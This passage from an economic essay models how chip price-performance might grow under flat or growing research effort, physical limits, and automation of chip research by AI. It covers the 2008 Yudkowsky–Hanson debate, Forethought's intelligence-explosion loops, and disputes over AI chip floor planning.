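The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If it hasn't, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. That date assumes that this decade's growth is 2,000-fold and that, once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year.

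A forecast that combines flat spending with steady hardware gains is hard to defend. If buyers stop increasing their spending, the research budgets of Nvidia, TSMC and their suppliers will probably stop growing too. In the strongest version of this objection, hardware gains would fall almost to zero.

The idea production function supports the objection but not that conclusion, because gains shrink only gradually when effort is constant. Even so, with r at 5.2, λ at 1 and constant effort, the 2,000-fold increase would take about 51 years instead of 23, which moves the essay's date from about 2050 to the late 2070s. Progress would be slower still if the budget were flat in dollars, because it would buy less research effort as wages rose.

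Moore's law held during decades in which research effort kept growing, so nobody has seen what it does without that growth. It also kept going when people failed to predict what would sustain it, as they often did. That record is a reasonable warning against forecasts based on one engineering obstacle, but it is a less convincing reason to trust the trend over a theory of its causes if research effort grows more slowly.

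Another reply is that research funded by the current boom has not yet reached the market. Chips in the early 2030s may benefit from it even if budgets have stopped growing by then. That would delay the slowdown, possibly for years, but it would not replace the missing growth afterwards.

Sales of chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers also fund chip research, as they did before the AI boom. The larger AI's share of the industry's income, the less these sales could make up for weaker AI demand. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, and totaled $196 billion in 2025.

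Prices could also fall without technical progress. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners directly, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. If competition cut the price of a given chip to a quarter over twenty years, price-performance would grow by an extra 7% a year during that time. Such a price cut can happen only once, though, and lower profits would leave chip companies with less money for research.

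### What sets the growth of research effort

Since effort is R&D spending divided by the wage, its growth has three parts:

growth of effort = growth of chip revenue + growth of the share spent on R&D − growth of skilled wages

An AI slump would affect R&D spending mainly through revenue, but a company could soften the effect by spending a larger share of its revenue on R&D. TSMC's share fell to 6.5% during the boom, below the 8.5% it had expected, so a company in that position could let the share rise again when sales weaken. If revenue stopped growing and the share rose from 6.5% to 8.5% over five years, R&D spending would still grow by about 5% a year. With skilled wages rising by 3% a year, research effort would grow by about 2%. After those five years, growth in effort would have to come from another source.

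Neither the share spent on R&D nor the chip industry's share of the economy can rise forever. If both are constant and wages keep pace with output per worker, research effort grows only as fast as the workforce. *GATE* assumes the world's workforce grows 0.25% a year. With r at 5.2, this would sustain price-performance growth of only 1.3% a year.

Slowing down that far would take more than a century, so the figure is of little use for forecasting the next two decades. Over twenty years, price-performance would still rise about 46-fold, only slightly more than with constant effort.

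Chip research still takes up little of the world economy. *GATE* puts global spending on it at about $100 billion a year, or about 0.09% of world output. This rough estimate starts from Intel's $17.5 billion in 2022 and assumes that the second-largest of 100 firms spends half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. If effort kept growing by 5.3% a year, research spending would take nearly fifty years to reach 1%. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and if spending is really $1 trillion, it is already close to 1%.

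The supply of engineers may therefore become a limit sooner than the supply of money. At a skilled wage of $100,000, $100 billion corresponds to a million effective researchers. Twenty years of growth at 5.3% would raise that number to 2.9 million. This is a tiny share of the world's 3.6 billion workers, but few of them can develop a new transistor, and training more takes years. If budgets grow faster than the supply of engineers, part of the money will go to higher wages.

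### Physical limits on hardware

Even if research effort keeps growing, chips might improve more slowly as they approach a physical limit, which the idea production function leaves out.

*GATE* sets its ceiling with an estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) of how energy-efficient today's type of silicon chip could become. Their central value for 4-bit numbers is about 5 × 10^15 calculations per joule, give or take a factor of about five (one standard deviation). *GATE* assumes that electricity falls to one cent per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10^24 calculations per dollar. Spread over ten years of use, that is 10^23 a year, or 100,000 times the starting value of 10^18.

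This ceiling is probably too high for *GATE*'s comparison. The starting value is based on Nvidia's H100 chip working with 16-bit numbers, while the limit is for 4-bit numbers, which take much less energy. By *GATE*'s own conversion, the 16-bit limit is about 3 × 10^14 calculations per joule, which would make the ceiling about 10^22 calculations a year per dollar, 10,000 times the starting value. The calculation also includes the cost of electricity but not the cost of the chips. However, a different kind of hardware might not have the same limit. *GATE* lets users choose any ceiling from 10^21 to 10^25.

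The model doesn't wait until chips reach the ceiling before slowing them down. It multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance that remains, measured in powers of ten:

remaining fraction = (log ceiling − log current level) / (log ceiling − log starting level)

The default ceiling is five powers of ten away, so the first tenfold gain lowers this fraction to four fifths, and the second lowers it to three fifths. Chip progress therefore slows long before it nears the limit. This gradual slowdown is an assumption, and engineers might instead keep up their pace until they reach the limit.

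If research effort keeps growing by 5.3% a year, with r at 5.2 and λ at 1, the default ceiling reduces the twenty-year gain from 245-fold to about 99-fold. With the lower ceiling for 16-bit numbers, the gain is about 80-fold. If effort instead stays constant, the default ceiling reduces the gain from 43-fold to 27-fold.

A ceiling also makes extra research less valuable. Without one, chips after twenty years are 5.7 times as good if research effort keeps growing as they are if it stays constant. With the default ceiling, they are only 3.7 times as good.

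*GATE* also limits total computing to what the Earth can support without overheating. Using 1% of the solar energy that reaches the planet, at nearly the maximum efficiency, would allow 2 × 10^38 calculations a year. That is about four billion times what the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, could do in a year.

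## What AI researchers would add to chip progress

As long as people do the research, effort on chips can't keep growing much faster than the supply of engineers. AI systems that could do chip research would remove that limit. A company could add researchers by buying computers, and each new generation of chips would run more of them for the same money. How much faster chips would then improve depends on r, the historical return to research, and on whether an r measured on whole research budgets still applies when only the labour part grows.

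### A one-off increase in effort

In the idea production function, doubling research effort doubles the current growth rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.3 if λ is 0.4, the value Erdil and colleagues found for a chess program. A tenfold increase in effort multiplies the growth rate by 10 if λ is 1 and by 2.5 if λ is 0.4.

As with any one-off increase, the speedup then fades. Suppose price-performance is growing by 27.5% a year, r is 5.2, λ is 1, and effort rises tenfold overnight and stays there. Growth jumps to 275% a year and takes 17 years to fall back to 27.5%. By then price-performance would be about 160,000 times higher, beyond *GATE*'s default ceiling, so physical limits would probably end the speedup first. With a λ of 0.4, growth jumps only to 69% but takes 28 years to fall back.

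### The condition for acceleration

AI researchers run on the product that they are improving. Suppose companies spend a fixed amount each year on running them, and that no other research input matters. When a dollar buys twice as many calculations, the same money runs twice as many researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. The idea production function becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

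Growth speeds up as chips improve if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. It stays constant if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this condition. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in A raises the yearly increase in A by more than 1%, counting all the ways A affects that increase. In the notation used here, the direct effect is 1 − β and AI researchers add λ. The paper describes the direct effect as well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For chips, however, a β of 0.19 makes it 0.81, so AI researchers would only have to add more than 0.19. For corn, soybeans and wheat, whose β is at least 3.7, they would have to add more than 3.7.

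With r at 5.2 and λ at 1, the first doubling of price-performance takes 1.9 years, the second 1.1 years and the third less than eight months. Under the equation, price-performance becomes infinite after four and a half years. Real chips can't improve infinitely, so the calculation is useful only until some limit takes effect.

### When only the labour grows

The estimate of r, about 5, is based on total R&D spending, which pays for machines and test wafers as well as wages. AI researchers would add only labour. If each input contributes in proportion to its share of the cost, the return to labour alone is r multiplied by labour's share, and this product has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

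With r at 5.2, labour's share must be above 19%. The rough estimate for TSMC is 22%, only just above that. If research effort has grown as fast as TSMC's accounts suggest, r is about 2.5, and labour's share would have to be above 40%.

The table shows how long chip price-performance would take to improve 100-fold. In each case, growth starts at 27.5% a year, AI researchers replace human researchers at the same cost, and their number then rises in proportion to A. The other research inputs stay constant, and the calculation ignores delays and physical limits.

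| λ | r | Share of research input that grows with A | Return to that share | Time to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | All | 5.2 | 4.4 years |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | All | 5.2 | 8.7 years |
| 1 | 5.2 | 60% | 3.1 | 7.6 years |
| 1 | 5.2 | 22% | 1.1 | 16 years |
| 1 | 2.5 | 22% | 0.6 | 26 years |
| 1 | 5.2 | None | 0 | 27 years |

If human research effort grows by 5.3% a year, as on the old trend, a 100-fold gain takes 17 years. If the labour share is 22%, AI researchers would therefore do little more than replace the growth in research budgets.

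TSMC's labour share may be lower than the whole industry's. The price of a chip-printing machine covers the wages of ASML's engineers, and if AI did their work too, more of the total would count as labour. Besides using better chips, companies could increase the number of AI researchers by buying more chips or finding more efficient algorithms. If these causes together doubled AI research labour every year, even a 22% share would sustain price-performance growth of about 79% a year.

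That result assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing machines without limit. Work by Growiec and colleagues on the American economy suggests that it can't. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.75, the middle of their range, and a labour share of 22%, even an unlimited number of researchers could raise research input only 2.1-fold. If λ is 1, growth would at most roughly double, and the feedback would then stop. If spending on machines kept growing at its old rate, chips would end up about 50 times better than they would otherwise have been, but would improve no faster than before. Nobody has estimated this elasticity for chip research, and it matters as much as r.

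### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, disagreed in a series of blog posts in 2008 about how strong such feedback has to be before growth accelerates. Moore's law was one of their examples.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky rejected the idea that Moore's law was already self-reinforcing because engineers use computers. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, and guessed that the next doubling would take 17 months instead of 18. Since ten years of doubling every 18 months is a hundredfold gain, his guess implies that a hundred times as much computing power would speed up chip research by only about 6%. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old computers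 together and pay slightly more. He acknowledged that he had no inside knowledge of Intel.

He then supposed that the researchers themselves were software running on the chips they designed. If the first doubling took 18 months, the next would take nine, because the researchers would be thinking twice as fast, and the one after that would take four and a half. The total time would approach 36 months as the doublings continued. If researchers running 64 times as fast needed ten years of their own time to overcome an obstacle, they would overcome it in eight calendar weeks.

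Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic. It requires sensors, robots, factories and customers to speed up as much as the researchers' thinking. It also makes researchers faster rather than adding more of them. Running a whole industry 100 times as fast yields 100 times as much progress per year, whatever λ is, while employing 100 times as many researchers yields only 6.3 times as much if λ is 0.4.

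Hanson preferred to start with a single quantity of labour that combined the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky objected that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and that a hundred times as many people aren't equivalent to a hundred times as many years. Hanson accepted that workers' speed might affect research differently from the other factors. But test wafers don't move through a factory any faster when the engineers think faster, so AI researchers that wait for the same experiments gain only part of the benefit of extra time.

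Hanson's broader objection was that loops like this are common. For example, cheaper transport allows larger markets, which allow more specialised producers, who can improve transport further. Yet together these loops usually produce steady exponential growth, because people find the easiest improvements first and many other factors hold growth back. A model of two quantities that speed each other up can produce an explosion if it leaves out everything else, so Hanson wanted evidence that the loop was much stronger than the forces against it. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that the case for rapidly self-improving AI rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

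The historical r is part of the evidence Hanson asked for. A value of 5 supports Yudkowsky if all research inputs grow together. Hanson's objection is stronger if only labour grows, because a simple loop leaves out factors such as machines and experiments.

Yudkowsky (2013) extended this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He reasoned that Moore's law depends on engineers' work rather than calendar time, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. If the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to prevent this, human engineers should have achieved less than exponential growth in the past. He also thought it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just when AI took over the research.

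This reasoning needs one more step, because human research effort was also growing. If effort grew faster than the technology, progress could have been exponential even with r below 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky notes that computing power had doubled faster than Intel's research investment, which means that r was above 1.

Yudkowsky also takes Intel's decision not to double its research staff as a sign that its most valuable discoveries must come one after another. Cost is at least as good an explanation, since Intel was already spending about 17% of its sales on R&D. But he suggests that λ might be higher for AI than for people, because every human engineer needs years of education, while AI systems could copy what one of them had learned. If so, estimates of λ from human research would understate what AI teams could do.

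By 2013, though, Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much. He thought an AI would improve its own algorithms and spread to existing computers before waiting for slow, expensive factories to produce a new generation of chips.

### The chip-technology loop

The more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) treats chip technology as one of three loops with different delays. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms. In the chip-technology loop, AI does all the intellectual work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the third loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

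Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop would accelerate by itself once AI had fully taken over the research, compared with about 50% for software and 75% for the two together. These are rough judgements that set aside regulation and conflict. The chip estimate relies on computing per dollar doubling about five times for each doubling of all hardware research inputs. They expect a lower return when only the intellectual work grows, but think it is probably still above 1.

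The figure of five is close to Davidson's earlier estimate of 5.2, so it should not count as independent evidence. The doubts about that estimate and about labour's share apply here too.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over chip research later than software research. Much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice inside chip companies, so AI developers have little data on it. The tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment.

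Each round of the loop also takes longer. Training a new AI model takes about three months, whereas fitting a new technology into a factory takes months, and printing enough chips to matter takes many more. The delay depends on the type of research. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design at once, but someone has to build and install new machines before it can use an improvement from ASML. Discoveries in materials science can take even longer.

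These delays limit how often better chips can help design their successors. If a full round takes two years, only five rounds fit into ten years, however many researchers work on them. AI might shorten the delays, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider it plausible that a large burst of software progress would do so before the chip loop got going.

They think the current type of chip could improve about 100-fold, and that the total gain could reach a million-fold if chips approached the minimum energy that physics allows for ordinary computation. The 100-fold gain in the table would therefore use up all the improvement left in the current type of chip. With all inputs growing and r at 5.2, growth would be fastest just as researchers needed a different kind of hardware.

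### Experiments, machines and factories

Developing a manufacturing process involves making test wafers, measuring them and changing the recipe. Suppose a project takes four years and the engineers spend half that time waiting for wafers and machines. Engineers who thought infinitely fast would still take two years, unless they needed fewer experiments.

Yudkowsky suggests a way to tell in which fields equipment limits progress. Most laboratories close at night, which implies that the researchers' thinking limits progress more than the equipment does. But astronomers and particle physicists book every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so thinking twice as fast would do little to speed up their work. For chips, one could check how many hours a day the machines on research production lines stand idle.

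If AI can do the thinking for little money, companies can spend what they save on wages on whatever limits their progress. But reallocating wages would bring only a modest gain. If labour makes up 22% of a research budget and its cost falls to zero, the company can buy 28% more machines and wafers. Larger gains would have to come from better experiments, more accurate simulation or faster instruments. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody had much reason to build faster instruments while human thought was the slowest part of the process, but he concedes that building them takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm.

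Cunningham and colleagues describe similar bottlenecks in research on AI algorithms. An input that hardly matters at first can become scarce as the others grow, so any acceleration may be brief. They estimate that AI research will accelerate only if a one-point rise in a common index of AI capability makes that research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure for recent years at roughly 9% and rising. These numbers can't be applied to chips. Algorithm researchers have an easier task in one respect, because most of their experiments need only computers.

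Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a factory adds about two years after the research is complete, and AI researchers keep running on the old chips until then. Faster construction would need progress in robotics and building work. That progress is part of the chip-production loop, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over last.

### AI in chip design

Chip design is easier to automate than manufacturing research because engineers can test most of their ideas in simulation. The best-known example is floor planning, which means deciding where to put a chip's large blocks of memory and other circuits. The arrangement affects the length of the wires, which in turn affects the chip's speed and power use.

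In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program trained by trial and error could produce chip floor plans in under six hours that were as good as or better than human engineers' plans. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that an older optimization technique and a commercial tool often did better. Google's researchers replied that Cheng and Kahng's team had not trained the program on earlier chips first and had used far less computing power.

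Both sides could be right about their own tests. A method that learns from earlier chips may work well at a company whose designs resemble each other, and less well for someone starting from scratch. The dispute also shows that AI's contribution is hard to measure, because ordinary software already did much of this work. AI should be compared with the best existing tools as well as with engineers working by hand.

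AI has since helped with the circuits themselves. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit. It said Google had included the simplified circuit in a forthcoming AI chip.

These design gains do little for Moore's law in the strict sense. If a better floor plan saves 5% of a chip's area, density rises by about 5% once, which is less than two months of progress at 35% a year. Designers would have to find another saving of that size every two months to keep up with the historical trend. Moore thought in 1975 that this source of density was almost exhausted.

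Chip design has more room to improve price-performance. Nvidia's 16-bit and matrix circuits raised speed about tenfold in two years, and AI might invent other specialised circuits, or invent them sooner. Such gains can reach the market without a new factory, so AI researchers would probably speed them up first.

Process gains, such as finer lines and smaller transistors, let every design hold more transistors. They also depend most on test wafers, new machines and upgraded factories. Automating chip design alone could therefore make computing cheaper for some years while transistor density grew no faster than before.
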